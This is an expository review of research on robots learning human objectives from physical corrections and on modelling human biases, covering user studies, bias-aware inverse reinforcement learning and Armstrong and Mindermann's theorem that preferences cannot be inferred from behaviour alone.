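Both user studies used a seven-jointed arm carrying a cup, and in both the experimenters assigned the objective. They showed each participant the robot's original movement and the desired one, and the participant pushed the arm to bring its movement closer to the desired one. Assigning the objective gave the experimenters a known right answer to score the learned weights against, and it also meant that participants didn't have to work out what they themselves wanted. No participant had used this robot before.

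The first study compared a robot that learned from pushes with one that gave way and then returned to its old plan. Ten people, all with technical backgrounds, attempted three tasks twice with each robot: keeping the cup upright, carrying it closer to the table, and keeping it away from a laptop. With the learning robot, they used less force and spent less time pushing, and the feature they were correcting ended up closer to its value in the desired movement (p < 0.0001 for each).

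Participants also rated the robots on seven-point scales. The learning robot scored 5.1 for understanding what they wanted and 4.8 for collaboration, compared with 1.7 and 1.8 for the other robot. Participants did not find the learning robot more predictable. One said that after a hard enough push it seemed to "fall into another mode", which suggests that people could see the learning only as a sudden change in behaviour. Each task had only one weight to learn, so the two update rules were the same and the study could not show unintended learning.

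The second study compared the two rules with twelve new participants. In one task the robot carried the cup too high but at the correct angle, so only the weight for the table was wrong. In the other, the height and the angle were both wrong. The experimenters told participants which rule the robot was using but not how to teach it.

| Measure | Only the table weight wrong | Both weights wrong |
|---|---|---|
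| Match between final and true weights | No significant difference | One feature at a time better |
| Final error in cup angle | One feature at a time better | One feature at a time better |
| Final error in table distance | All at once better | One feature at a time better |
| Updates in the wrong direction | Fewer with one feature at a time | Fewer with one feature at a time |

When both weights were wrong, the one-feature rule was clearly better. When only the table distance was wrong, it protected the cup's angle, which was already right, but learned the table distance less well (p < 0.001). Losey and colleagues suggest that the restriction is more useful in more complex teaching tasks, and leave open which rule is better for simple ones. One possible reason for the poorer result, based on the arithmetic above, is that the one-feature rule discarded the part about the table whenever a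 downward push happened to turn the cup more than it lowered it.

The participants' ratings agreed with the count of wrong-direction updates. They found the one-feature robot better at updating what they meant to correct (p = 0.03) and less likely to need its changes undone (p < 0.01), but they did not feel they had taught it more successfully overall. How long and how hard people pushed did not differ significantly between the two rules, so the saving of about a third in the simulation did not carry over to people's effort. The study was small, and because participants knew the rule, some may have adapted their pushes to it. The robot had only two weights to learn, both for features that are easy to see. Losey and colleagues acknowledge that real tasks may involve many more features, some of them hard for people to grasp.

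### Reading several pushes together

The update rule sums over pushes, which assumes that the pushes are independent given θ. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) describes a task where this assumption fails even though the person makes no mistake. Two robot arms are carrying a full grocery bag towards a wet part of the table. The user wants the bag to end up somewhere dry without being squeezed or stretched. She can push only one arm at a time, so she moves the first arm, which briefly deforms the bag, and then moves the second to restore its shape. A learner that interprets the first push on its own infers that she does not mind the bag being deformed.

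If the robot instead waits until she has finished and learns only from the final path, it learns nothing during the task. The final path can also be misleading, because some stretches have the right distance from obstacles and others have the right bag shape, but few have both.

Li and colleagues instead score the whole sequence. Under a candidate θ, the score of a sequence is the sum of the rewards of the paths after each push, with earlier paths counting for less, minus a penalty for the total effort. The noisy-optimal model then applies to sequences:

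P(sequence | θ) ≈ exp(score of her sequence under θ − best possible score under θ).

The second term approximates the normaliser with the best score a person with this θ could have achieved using the same number of pushes. Suppose her two pushes score 3.5 if bag shape matters and 5 if it doesn't. A person who cared about the shape could have scored at most 4, while one who did not could have ignored the bag and scored 7. The two likelihoods are exp(−0.5) and exp(−2), or about 0.61 and 0.14, so the evidence favours the first hypothesis by more than four to one, even though its raw score is lower. Finding the best possible score is slow because the computer must choose when to push as well as how, so Li and colleagues do it in advance for a set of candidate θ, trying random timings and optimising the pushes for each. During the task, the robot only looks up the results.

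They tested the method with 15 people who steered simulated robots in a web browser and nine who pushed two real arms carrying a bag. The experimenters again assigned the objective. In the browser task with one robot, the final path was about as informative as the full sequence of corrections, because one correction at a time was enough to fix everything. With two robots, the final path was much less informative than the sequence. In the task with real arms, the learner chose among three candidates for θ. It picked the right one 82% of the time from the full sequence, 53% from the final path and 31% when it treated the pushes as independent. Random guessing would be right a third of the time, so treating the pushes as independent was no better than chance.

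With some participants, the learner that treated pushes as independent at first favoured the correct θ but moved away from it as more pushes arrived, because its assumption of independence was wrong. However, choosing among three candidates is much easier than estimating continuous weights. Accuracy also varied widely between participants, with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points for the sequence method.

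### Working out what the push was about

The one-feature rule uses the size of a change as a clue to what the person meant, and later work looks for better clues. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) keeps the same model of a push and the same feature difference, but lets the user speak while she pushes. A language model marks which features her words concern, and these marks set the variance of the prior for each feature. Features she mentioned keep a variance of about α and can change freely, while the others get a variance close to zero and hardly change.

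For the push that changed the features by (0.6, 0.25), "lower" would mark only the table and give (0.30, 0), the same result as the one-feature rule. For the clumsier push of (0.25, 0.6), it would give (0.125, 0), where the one-feature rule changed only the wrong weight. If she said "lower and straighter", both weights could change at once. A second language model also outputs a proposed change to each weight and a confidence level, and the update balances this proposal against the push. When a person gives a vague instruction such as "Stay away!" near both a puddle and a traffic cone, the first model marks both features, and the second outputs a cautious change with only moderate confidence.

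In simulated driving and in a manipulation task, QuickLAP reduced the error in the learned reward by over 70% compared with learning from pushes alone and with simpler ways of combining pushes and words. Participants in two user studies also preferred the behaviour it learned. However, the method relies on the language model to mark the right feature. If the model marks the wrong one, the prior keeps the right feature's weight almost fixed, even when the push clearly showed that it should change.

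Dragging a robot's arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the table's edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture, and any of these could be the reason for the correction. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) remove this ambiguity by having the person move objects instead of the arm. In their system, FERRET, the robot repeats the same movement while the person rearranges a virtual scene until the movement is acceptable. Because the motion stays the same, only the object the person moved can explain the edit. An edit can also express wishes that a push can't, such as wanting a cup on the table to be further from the laptop.

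Losey and colleagues assume that the robot already has its features, whereas FERRET learns the feature itself, here a map of where the arm should not go. In one test, a harmless cup stood beside a laptop that the robot should avoid. None of the models that Ngui and colleagues tried could identify the laptop as the object to avoid from movements of the robot, and all of them marked the area around both objects as forbidden. One model learned a map close to the right one from edits that moved the laptop. With the same kind of edits, two others made the forbidden area too wide, and an older method failed to connect the feature with the laptop. Ngui and colleagues produced all the edits themselves, so the tests show what ideal edits could convey. They plan a user study of how people choose between moving the robot and moving the scene.

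*StROL* (Mehta, Meng and colleagues, 2023) leaves the person's input as it is and changes the update rule by adding a correction term, which is learned before anyone uses the robot. The designer supplies a prior over θ and a simulated person whose actions are the ideal ones plus a disturbance, which can be random, systematic or both. Training adjusts the correction term so that the estimate reaches the true θ from a wider range of starting points despite the disturbance. Mehta and colleagues list the method's dependence on the designer's prior and human model as a limitation, and their experiments suggest that more accurate versions of both would improve the results. These methods all assume that a feature the robot already has, or one it can learn, explains the push. Situational confidence addresses the separate problem of estimating whether any of the robot's existing features explains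 it.

### When people step in

The update rule uses a push but not the seconds before it, when the user watched and chose not to interfere. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) examined this omission with much more data than the earlier studies had. In the experiment, 120 people supervised a robot arm that put blocks into matching holes, and they made 3,585 corrections in 7,435 trials. Participants believed the robot was learning from them, but it followed preset paths, some of which led to the wrong hole.

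The researchers trained a model to predict whether and when a person would step in. One version received seven features of the robot's motion, such as whether it was heading for the goal, how steadily it moved and how easily a person could tell its aim. The other received only a noisy-optimal measure of the path's efficiency. The seven-feature version identified interventions better, particularly when the test included late ones. This is evidence that path efficiency isn't the only reason people intervene. It is weaker evidence against the noisy-optimal model in general, because that model's reward could include all seven features.

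The time at which the person intervened also helped the robot infer where she wanted the block, beyond what it could infer from where she grasped the arm and the direction in which she first moved it. This held for corrections in the first 90% of the movement. When the researchers included the last tenth, timing made the estimate worse. Once the person had let go of the arm, timing added nothing, because people usually released it almost exactly at the goal. The benefit of timing is therefore an earlier guess, which a robot could use to help while the correction is still going on.

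Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, turned 876 of these corrections into two kinds of comparisons. The first pairs each point of the corrected movement with the corresponding point of the plan it replaced, and counts the corrected one as better. The second rests on the assumption that each moment was slightly worse than the one before, until the person intervened. The learner fits a value to each moment using a model similar to the noisy-optimal model for two options, but with normally distributed errors instead of Gumbel-distributed ones.

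This approach assumes only that a correction improves on the plan, not that it is the best the person could have done. Comparisons from after the intervention were especially good for inferring the goal. Those from before it were best for predicting when the next intervention would come, with an average error of just under a second. Using both kinds did well on both tasks, including for people whose corrections were not in the training data. With a neural network as the value function, the mismatch between the inferred and true goals was about 0.07 on Wang and Fitzgerald's measure when the learner compared individual points, and 0.70 when it compared whole movements. With a weighted sum of features, the form of reward that Losey and colleagues use, the mismatch was above 1.5 in both cases.

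Training required the true goal of each trial, which a robot in someone's home would not know. Wang and Fitzgerald also did not use the learned values to control a robot, so whether those values would reduce the number of corrections people need to make remains untested.

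## The case for modelling systematic mistakes

The one-feature rule removes some systematic mistakes from a push, but it doesn't explain why people make them. Other researchers want the learner to model the cause. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing she could stop. A learner that treats her choices as preferences plus random noise will predict her behaviour very well but wrongly conclude that she wants to smoke. A learner whose model includes temptation doesn't have to treat her smoking as evidence of a preference.

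### A walk past the donut shop

Evans and colleagues model temptation with hyperbolic discounting, in which the appeal of a reward falls steeply at first and then more slowly as the delay grows. In the simplest version, a person divides the value of a reward that is d days away by 1 + d. She prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, which feels like $55. But she prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because 110/32 is slightly more than 100/31. When the thirtieth day arrives, she changes her mind and takes the $100. A "naive" planner does not foresee this change, while a "sophisticated" one does and may take a longer route to avoid the temptation.

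One of their simulated walkers, Alice, is naive. She heads for a vegetarian cafe but passes a donut shop and eats there instead, although another branch of the same shop was closer to her starting point. An example with invented numbers illustrates what a learner can infer from this. Suppose the donuts are worth 10 and the cafe meal 18, and Alice divides each value by one plus the number of minutes to reach it. One donut branch is four minutes away on another road, the second is five minutes away on the road to the cafe, and the cafe is seven minutes away. At the start, the meal feels worth 18/8 = 2.25 and the nearest donuts 10/5 = 2, so Alice sets off for the cafe. At the door of the second branch, the donuts feel worth 10 and the meal 18/3 = 6, so she goes in.

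A noisy-optimal learner cannot explain this walk well. If Alice preferred donuts, she should have gone to the nearer branch, and if she preferred the cafe, she should have kept walking. A learner with a model of how she discounts can infer the meal's value from her walk. Alice set off for the cafe, so the meal must be worth more than 16, and she gave in on the way, so it must be worth less than 30. If a perfect planner had walked to the cafe and eaten there, the learner could have inferred only that the meal was worth more than 10.

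In practice the learner doesn't know how a person discounts. Evans and colleagues therefore compute a posterior over her rewards, her beliefs about which shops are open, how strongly she discounts, whether she is naive or sophisticated, and how noisy her choices are. In one test, the walker chose donuts twice and the cafe once. The learner inferred a 0.59 probability that she preferred the cafe, whereas a learner without temptation in its model inferred that she preferred donuts and attributed the cafe visit to noise.

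Evans and colleagues had no true preference to check this against, so they compared it with the judgement of 50 people who saw the same three walks. 54% of them thought that the walker preferred the cafe. This is weak support, because the stated margin of error is seven points, which includes an even split. In another experiment, 120 people rated explanations for a single walk. They rated temptation highest for the naive route and avoiding temptation highest for the sophisticated one. But these participants had already seen two walks that suggested a preference for the cafe. Evans and colleagues themselves call for a better standard than other people's guesses.

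### Biases as changes to the planning equation

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, extended this approach to many biases at once. They started from the Bellman equation, which describes perfect planning:

V(s) = max over actions of Σ P(s′) × [r + γ × V(s′)].

Here V(s) is the value of situation s, P(s′) is the probability that the action leads to situation s′, r is the reward for that step, and γ (gamma) is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count slightly less. A perfect planner calculates the value of every situation and always takes the action with the highest total. Each bias changes one part of the equation.

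| Part | What replaces it | The person it describes |
|---|---|---|
| The maximum over actions | An average that favours better actions, with strength β | A noisy-optimal planner |
| The probabilities P | P raised to a power n and rescaled | Someone who overestimates her control (n above 1) or underestimates it (n below 1) |
| The probabilities P | P multiplied by exp(ω × value of the outcome) | An optimist (positive ω) or a pessimist (negative ω) |
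| The reward r | log(1 + r) for gains, −c × log(1 + size of the loss) for losses | Someone who is insensitive to scale and, if c is large, averse to losses |
| The sum of present and future | The larger of the present reward and a blend of present and future | Someone who cares mainly about the most intense moment |
| The discount γ | A smaller γ, a limit of h steps, or hyperbolic discounting | A short-sighted person |

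For example, if a move goes as intended 80% of the time and slips to each side 10% of the time, a person with n = 2 plans as if it succeeded 97% of the time. The noisy-optimal model covers only the first row.

Chan and colleagues tested these biases on simulated people, because researchers can't assign a bias to a real person or observe her true reward. They generated 20 random decision problems, each with ten situations and two actions. In each problem, the learner observed a simulated person's actions and computed an exact posterior over 64 candidate reward functions. In the first tests, the learner was given the person's exact bias and its strength.

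With 30 observed steps, every bias except the one that distorts gains and losses had some strength at which the learner inferred the reward better than from a perfect planner. A strong optimist was the most informative, followed by someone who thought outcomes were much more random than they are, and then by a noisy-optimal person with β = 10. Many other strengths made inference worse, particularly at the extremes.

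### A short-sighted walker and a short-sighted driver

A five-by-five grid of slippery ice, which Chan and colleagues also used, illustrates the reason most clearly. A walker can reach either of two rewards, each worth between 0 and 4, and loses 10 points if she falls into a hole. A perfect planner detours around the hole to the larger reward. If that reward is worth 4, she takes the same route whether the other is worth 1 or 0, so her walk does not help the learner tell these cases apart. A walker who plans only five steps ahead earns less, but she goes for the smaller reward if it is worth 1 and behaves differently if it is worth 0, so the learner can distinguish the two cases.

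The same short-sightedness misleads a learner that does not know about it. In another example from this grid, a walker who looks at most four steps ahead can see only one of the rewards, so she goes to it. The learner assumes she is a noisy-optimal planner, who would take this path only if the reward at its end were not much smaller than the other one. It therefore concludes that the distant reward can't be worth much more than the near one, although the walk contains no information about the distant reward's value. Watching her repeat the walk makes the learner more confident of this conclusion.

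In the driving task, a simulated driver wants to merge into the right lane, where two slower cars are travelling, without losing speed. The learner is given the number of steps ahead she plans and has to infer which of four weights she gives to speed. Drivers who plan seven steps ahead merge between the two cars whatever weight they give to speed. Those who plan three or five steps ahead leave the road to overtake if they give speed a high weight.

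| Steps planned ahead | Average log loss | Candidate weights still open, in effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 2.3 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 4.0 |

Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the learner gives the true weight. Four equally likely candidates give a log loss of 1.386, so the learner learned almost nothing from the drivers who planned furthest ahead. Observing the drivers who planned three steps ahead halved its uncertainty. A second algorithm, which computes only the best-fitting weights, showed a similar pattern. The similarity between its estimate and the true weights was 0.999 for drivers who planned three steps ahead and 0.350 for those who planned seven, on a scale where 1 means the same proportions. The researchers started this algorithm at the true weights to keep it from getting stuck on a wrong answer, so a real system would probably do worse.

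Chan and colleagues also proved that the advantage can be arbitrarily large, and noisy-optimal choice is enough to show this. If one option is worth nothing and the other is worth 1, 2 or 3 units, a perfect chooser always takes the better one, so a learner can't tell from her choices how much it is worth. A noisy-optimal person takes it more often the more it is worth, so a learner that knows her β can work out the value from how often she takes it, given enough observations.

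These advantages disappear if the learner has the wrong model. When Chan and colleagues had the learner model people with other biases as noisy-optimal, the loss was much larger than any difference between the biases. Sometimes the learner became confident in a wrong answer and would have done better to ignore the person and keep its prior. They found the same kind of harm in the driving task.

Part of that loss may come from misplaced confidence, since Chan and colleagues fixed β at 10 for the random problems instead of fitting it to each person. A fairer test of whether a bias is worth modelling would compare a model of the bias with a calibrated β. In Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, calibrating β greatly reduced regret for some of the biased people.

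### People who misunderstand the machine

A false belief about how the world works produces a different kind of systematic mistake. The person plans sensibly, but she is wrong about what her actions will do. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) proposed inferring what she believes each action does. They assume that she is noisy-optimal, except that these beliefs replace the true probabilities in the planning equation.

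Their method first has the person carry out tasks whose rewards the system knows. It then searches for the beliefs under which her actions are most probable, and uses those beliefs to infer what she wants in new tasks. A single known task isn't enough, because if the person always has to reach the same target, the system can explain anything she does by supposing she thinks every action leads there. With several targets, one set of beliefs has to explain her actions for all of them. The researchers also tried assuming that she only expects outcomes that some real action could produce, which helped when her beliefs were wrong in the same way everywhere.

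The arrow keys set a point's acceleration, but one simulated user believed they set its speed and that the point would stop when she let go, so she kept overshooting the target. The method correctly recovered her beliefs, including that the point had no inertia. In a grid where a user had the direction keys mixed up, standard inverse reinforcement learning failed to recover the reward until it was given the learned beliefs. A method that tried to learn the beliefs and rewards together, without any known tasks, did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first.

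Reddy and colleagues then asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player uses three engines to steer a spacecraft to a landing site. The players crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity. The beliefs that best explained their actions matched a slower version of the game with weaker forces. The researchers used these beliefs to help the players. For each key press, the system inferred where the player expected the craft to go and chose the action that would take it there. Players crashed much less and landed successfully much more often (p < 0.0001 for both). On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

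The model fitted to each player's own attempts was the same as the one fitted to earlier players, which suggests that the players shared a mistake. It is less clear that the mistake was a false belief, since players who understood the physics but reacted too slowly might also have looked as if they were playing a slower game. Reddy and colleagues also mention that people may plan with a simplified model even when they know the real one. Why players made the mistake hardly matters for assistance, but it matters more for predicting how they would play with more time to think. The experiment with people tested only assistance. The evidence that the method improves the learned reward comes from simulation, and this use of the method requires an accurate model of the machine and assumes that the person's beliefs stay the same.

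False beliefs can also distort ratings. Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that avoids the living room because it slips on hardwood. An owner who does not know this may give it a low rating for behaving sensibly. Their method assumes that she compares what the robot does with what she would expect, given her wishes and her beliefs about the robot. The method then infers both her wishes and her beliefs from her ratings.

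In one simulation, the rater believed that the robot's "up" command moved it down and its "down" command moved it up. When the robot moved towards something she valued, she could therefore think it was heading for something she wanted to avoid and give it a low rating. A learner that assumed she understood the commands inferred roughly the reverse of her preferences. Its distance from the true reward was 26.7, compared with 12.2 for the method that also inferred her beliefs.

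Gong and Zhang also had people rate a robot that fetches coffee and can carry an umbrella in the rain, at the risk of spilling the coffee. One group saw a wheeled robot and the other a humanoid, with 12 valid responses in each group. The researchers had set the humanoid to spill less, but participants expected it to spill more (3.58 against 2.92 on a five-point scale). They also cared more about the humanoid getting wet (3.67 against 2.83). From the ratings, the method that inferred participants' beliefs gave the right result, that they worried more about the humanoid getting wet. The method that assumed their beliefs were correct gave the opposite result.

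A likely explanation is that people who expected the humanoid to spill were less pleased to see it carry an umbrella. A learner that assumed they knew better would take this reluctance to mean that they didn't mind it getting wet. The reversal is in the comparison between the two groups, not necessarily in each participant's preference. The study had few participants and the differences were only just significant (p = 0.047 and p = 0.027), so it shows that such a reversal can happen outside simulations but not how often.

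### When similar options look like a preference

A learner can also infer a false preference from someone who makes no mistake at all. Suppose that a robot can pass an obstacle by either of two nearly identical routes on the left or by one route on the right. A person who doesn't care which side it takes chooses right half the time. The noisy-optimal model treats the three routes as separate options, so if the left routes are worth 0 and the right one is worth r, it requires at β = 1 that

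exp(r) / (exp(r) + 1 + 1) = 1/2.

Then exp(r) = 2, so r = ln 2, or about 0.69. The learner infers that she values the right-hand route 0.69 units more than the others. With ten near-copies on the left, the false preference would be ln 10, or about 2.3.

This follows from Luce's axiom, which fixes the odds between any two options. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, argue that the axiom suits distinct options but not movements, which come in endless slight variations. Their model, LESS, divides the exponential of each movement's reward by the density of similar movements around it:

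P(movement) ∝ exp(reward) / density.

Two movements count as similar if their features are close, and the data determine how close they must be. In the example, the left routes each have a density of 2 and the right one has a density of 1. Each left route therefore contributes 1/2, and the equation correctly gives r = 0.

Bobu and colleagues tested this online. One group chose between a left and a right route of equal length, and 47.5% went left. A second group of 37 people could also choose from two more routes on the right, similar to the original right-hand one. The noisy-optimal model predicts that only 23% of the second group would go left, while LESS predicts no change from 47.5%. The actual figure was 41%, which differs significantly from the first prediction but not from the second. Using the exponential formula with β = 1, we would infer from the second group's choices a preference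 of about 0.73 units for the left route, although the first group had, if anything, slightly preferred the right. People also favoured one of the three right-hand routes over the other two, which LESS did not predict.

The density of options also affects how much a learner infers from a demonstration. If many similar movements are possible, the noisy-optimal model gives each a low probability, so the learner infers too little from any one of them. It infers too much from a demonstration in a sparse region, where few similar movements are possible. In one simulation with demonstrations of both kinds, the noisy-optimal learner practically ignored those in the dense region. The learner happened to reach the right answer, but it would have been just as confident in a wrong one if the misleading demonstrations had been in the sparse region.

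With a real robot arm, the learner can't list every movement, so it works with a sample. Bobu and colleagues had 12 people demonstrate how to carry a coffee mug, and repeated the inference with different samples. When the task was to keep the mug away from a laptop, LESS gave more consistent answers than the noisy-optimal model with samples of up to 100 movements, but the difference disappeared with 300 or more. When they pooled all 12 demonstrations, the noisy-optimal model was more consistent. The researchers didn't know the true rewards, so these results don't show which model was more accurate.

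### Learning the bias from data

All of these methods require a researcher to specify what kind of mistake people make. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) investigated whether a learner could discover the kind of mistake for itself. They used a neural network to represent the person's planning and fitted it to simulated people walking through grids with walls. Some planned perfectly and others had various biases, and the researchers also made a noisy version of each.

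Shah and colleagues judged each learned reward by how much true reward a perfect planner would collect by pursuing it. They also moved the walls to see whether the learned planning process could predict what the same person would do in a new grid. Chan and colleagues report that learning the bias had only a very limited advantage over assuming noisy optimality. Shah and colleagues attributed this to the neural network, which is more brittle than exact planning. The result is therefore better evidence about that network than about whether learning a bias could work in principle.

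A learner this flexible also needs further evidence or an assumption to choose between explanations of the same behaviour. If a person walks around a rug, it could be because she dislikes rugs, or because she loves them but plans so badly that she always misses them. Tasks with known rewards rule out the second explanation, because they show how she behaves when her aim is known. Assuming that people plan fairly well also makes it unlikely, but that assumption is itself a loose model of the person.

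### People who are still finding out what they like

A person's bias can also change while the system observes them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* considers a user whose bias changes in this way, such as a viewer who tries several kinds of film before settling on thrillers. The paper's weaker assumption requires only that her average shortfall from the best choice shrink towards zero. The system can then learn what she likes best by predicting that it is whatever she chose last. The total shortfall of these predictions is at most one unit more than hers.

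However, the paper also proves that under this assumption no method can reliably learn how much she likes each option. A viewer who has settled on thrillers behaves the same way whether she likes them slightly more than comedies or ten times as much. The same problem arises with the perfect planner, because someone who stops making mistakes no longer reveals how much worse off each mistake would leave her.

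The paper's stronger assumption is that the viewer chooses according to the noisy-optimal formula, with a known β, using her current estimate of her tastes. The system can then recover the sizes of the rewards from how often she picks each option. If she picks thrillers 80 times and comedies 20 times at β = 1, it infers that the reward for thrillers is higher by ln 4, or about 1.4 units. Adding the same amount to every reward would not change her choices, so the system has to fix the total in advance. The paper leaves open whether similar guarantees hold for this kind of viewer under its other measures of success.

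### If the model of the mistake is wrong

A detailed model of a person's mistakes can itself be wrong. A designer who assumes that a driver is short-sighted, when she is in fact optimistic, may add a new error by correcting for a bias she doesn't have. In tests of LESS, the learner that did better was the one using the model that the simulated people followed, whether that was LESS or the noisy-optimal model. A richer model is therefore no safer by default, and a designer needs some evidence that people behave as it predicts.

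Chan and colleagues reply that the model can be fairly rough. A learner given the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still did better in many cases than one that assumed noisy optimality. So did a learner given the wrong form of short-sightedness, which treated someone who planned a fixed number of steps as someone who discounted the future heavily, or the reverse. But the noisy-optimal learner did so badly in their tests that beating it is a low bar. They acknowledge that the system still needs a precise model of a person's bias to learn more from her than from a perfect planner.

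Simulations by Hong and colleagues help explain why a rough model can be good enough. Some of their simulated people underestimated how often their moves would go wrong, while the learner treated them as noisy-optimal. The error in the learned reward depended less on how wrong a person's beliefs were than on how much those beliefs changed her behaviour. A designer can therefore leave out a bias that rarely affects behaviour in the task.

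The learner can also consider several explanations at once, as Evans and colleagues do. When they asked participants to explain a walk without telling them what the walker knew, participants cited false beliefs and plain preferences more often than temptation, and the model ranked the explanations in much the same way. A posterior spread over all three is less likely to be confidently wrong. But it can't account for a cause that nobody included, and it may remain spread out however long the system observes the person. Gong and Zhang accept that different combinations of reward and belief can fit the same ratings. They argue that Armstrong and Mindermann's 2018 result that behaviour alone cannot determine both a person's preferences and her way of choosing applies only when the way of choosing is unknown. The results of their own method depend on its assumption that people plan well according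 to their beliefs and rate the robot accordingly.

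## The case for distrusting any fixed model of the person

Every method described so far assumes a model of how a person's wishes lead to her actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a learner cannot infer this model from behaviour alone, however much it observes. Suppose a user keeps pushing the robot's arm down. She may want the cup low and be acting sensibly, or she may want it high and always do the opposite of what would help her. Both explanations predict every push equally well, even though the second is absurd.

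### A reward and its mirror image

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a pair (p, R), where R is her reward function and p is her planner. The planner takes a reward function and returns a policy, which specifies what she does in every situation. It contains all her skill and all her biases. The learner observes only the policy, p(R). To set aside the problem of scarce data, they assume that the learner already knows her whole policy, so further observation adds nothing.

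Even then, every reward function remains possible. For any R, there is a planner that ignores the reward function it receives and always returns the policy she actually follows. Sensible explanations also have a mirror image. Write −p for the planner that treats any reward function as p would treat its negative. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R).

A perfectly rational person with reward R acts exactly like a perfectly anti-rational person with reward −R. The noisy-optimal model has the same symmetry because it multiplies β by the weights θ. A β of 1 with weights (0.5, 0) gives the same probabilities as a β of −1 with weights (−0.5, 0). Designers exclude the second reading by requiring β to be at least zero, an assumption about people that no set of choices could confirm.

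Other ambiguities in reward learning do less harm than the mirror image, which fits a person's behaviour in every setting. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number changes neither a rational person's behaviour nor her ranking of outcomes. Her behaviour in one setting may fit several rankings, but a learner can decide between them by observing her in enough other settings.

A robot that cannot exclude any reward function can do very badly. Armstrong and Mindermann use a 2017 result by Everitt and colleagues, which shows that for any policy the robot follows, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half of the largest possible. Take the reward function with the widest gap, M, between the best and worst policies. If the robot's policy falls short of the best by x under that function, it falls short by M − x under the function's negative, because the best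 and worst policies swap places. Either x or M − x must be at least M/2.

### Why preferring simple explanations does not help

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They compare the sensible pair with some degenerate pairs that fit the same behaviour.

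| Planner | Reward | What the pair implies about the person |
|---|---|---|
| Does what she does, whatever the reward | Zero for everything | She wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants exactly what she does and never errs |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She always does what she likes least |

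The proof that these pairs are simple has two steps. First, for any pair that fits her behaviour, applying the planner to the reward function gives her policy. Adding a few instructions to a program for the pair therefore gives a program for her policy, so the policy cannot be much more complex than the simplest pair that fits it. Second, adding a few instructions to a program for her policy, such as "return 1 if this is what she would do, and 0 otherwise", gives a program for any pair in the table. The complexity of each pair in the table is therefore within a small constant, c, of the complexity of the simplest pair that fits. If the simplest pair takes a million bits and the extra instructions take a thousand, a degenerate pair takes at most 1,001,000 bits.

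The mirror image of the sensible pair is about as simple, because a program can produce it by adding two minus signs. Counting running time as well as program length does not change the result much. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the pairs in the table, but a mixture that uses one of them in half of all situations and another in the rest could still meet that requirement.

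The constant depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann concede that someone could rig a language so that the sensible pair has the shortest program. They assume a "reasonable" language, in which operations such as negation are short, but there is no agreed definition of one.

They also conjecture that the sensible pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones, because an account of human error has to contain so much detail. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full planner would have to reproduce such differences. People in different cultures also disagree about which choices are mistakes, and people even disagree with their own earlier judgements, so a sensible pair contains information about whoever made the judgement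 as well as about the person being modelled.

If the conjecture is false, the learner gains little. A prior that halves the probability of a pair for every extra bit could favour the sensible pair over a degenerate one by a factor of at most 2^c. For c = 10 that is a substantial factor of about a thousand, but the odds would depend on the choice of language, and observation would never change them because both pairs predict the same behaviour.

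Physics seems to face a similar difficulty, since many ways of dividing the world into laws and starting conditions give the same predictions. Physicists can usually ignore this because they want the predictions. But a robot that learns a reward discards the planner and acts on the reward alone, so two pairs of planner and reward that predict the same behaviour can lead it to do opposite things.

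### Why accurate prediction is not enough

The researcher Paul Christiano reached a related conclusion without a theorem, in an essay that the AI Alignment Forum reposted in a series on learning human values. In what he calls the easy goal inference problem, a learner has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and it has to find any reasonable approximation to what she wants. He considers the problem wide open even with these advantages.

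Christiano argues that a system can match an expert by predicting what she would do and doing the same, but to improve on her it must distinguish her mistakes from the behaviour it should keep. Only the error model contains that information, so he writes that it "isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair". Better prediction doesn't produce a better error model, because a perfect predictor reproduces her mistakes along with everything else. Machine learning normally ranks models by how well they predict, so it has no standard for judging error models.

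Christiano also doubts that researchers can write the error model by hand. He expects that fully describing how people depart from the rational pursuit of their goals would be about as hard as fully describing human behaviour. Further progress in cognitive science might solve the problem, but he thinks it more likely to show that the problem was badly posed.

He makes an exception for narrow domains, where people act roughly rationally and a simple error model is roughly right. His example is driving from one place to another, as opposed to designing a city or running a company. Carrying a cup across a table is clearly a narrow task like driving. His argument therefore counts less against the robots in these experiments than against extending their methods to decisions that nobody makes well.

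### Assumptions that break the tie

Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility of learning what people want. People constantly judge what others want and when others are acting foolishly, and these judgements often agree. The theorem applies to human observers too, so people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and hope a small set of them would let a learner infer the rest from data.

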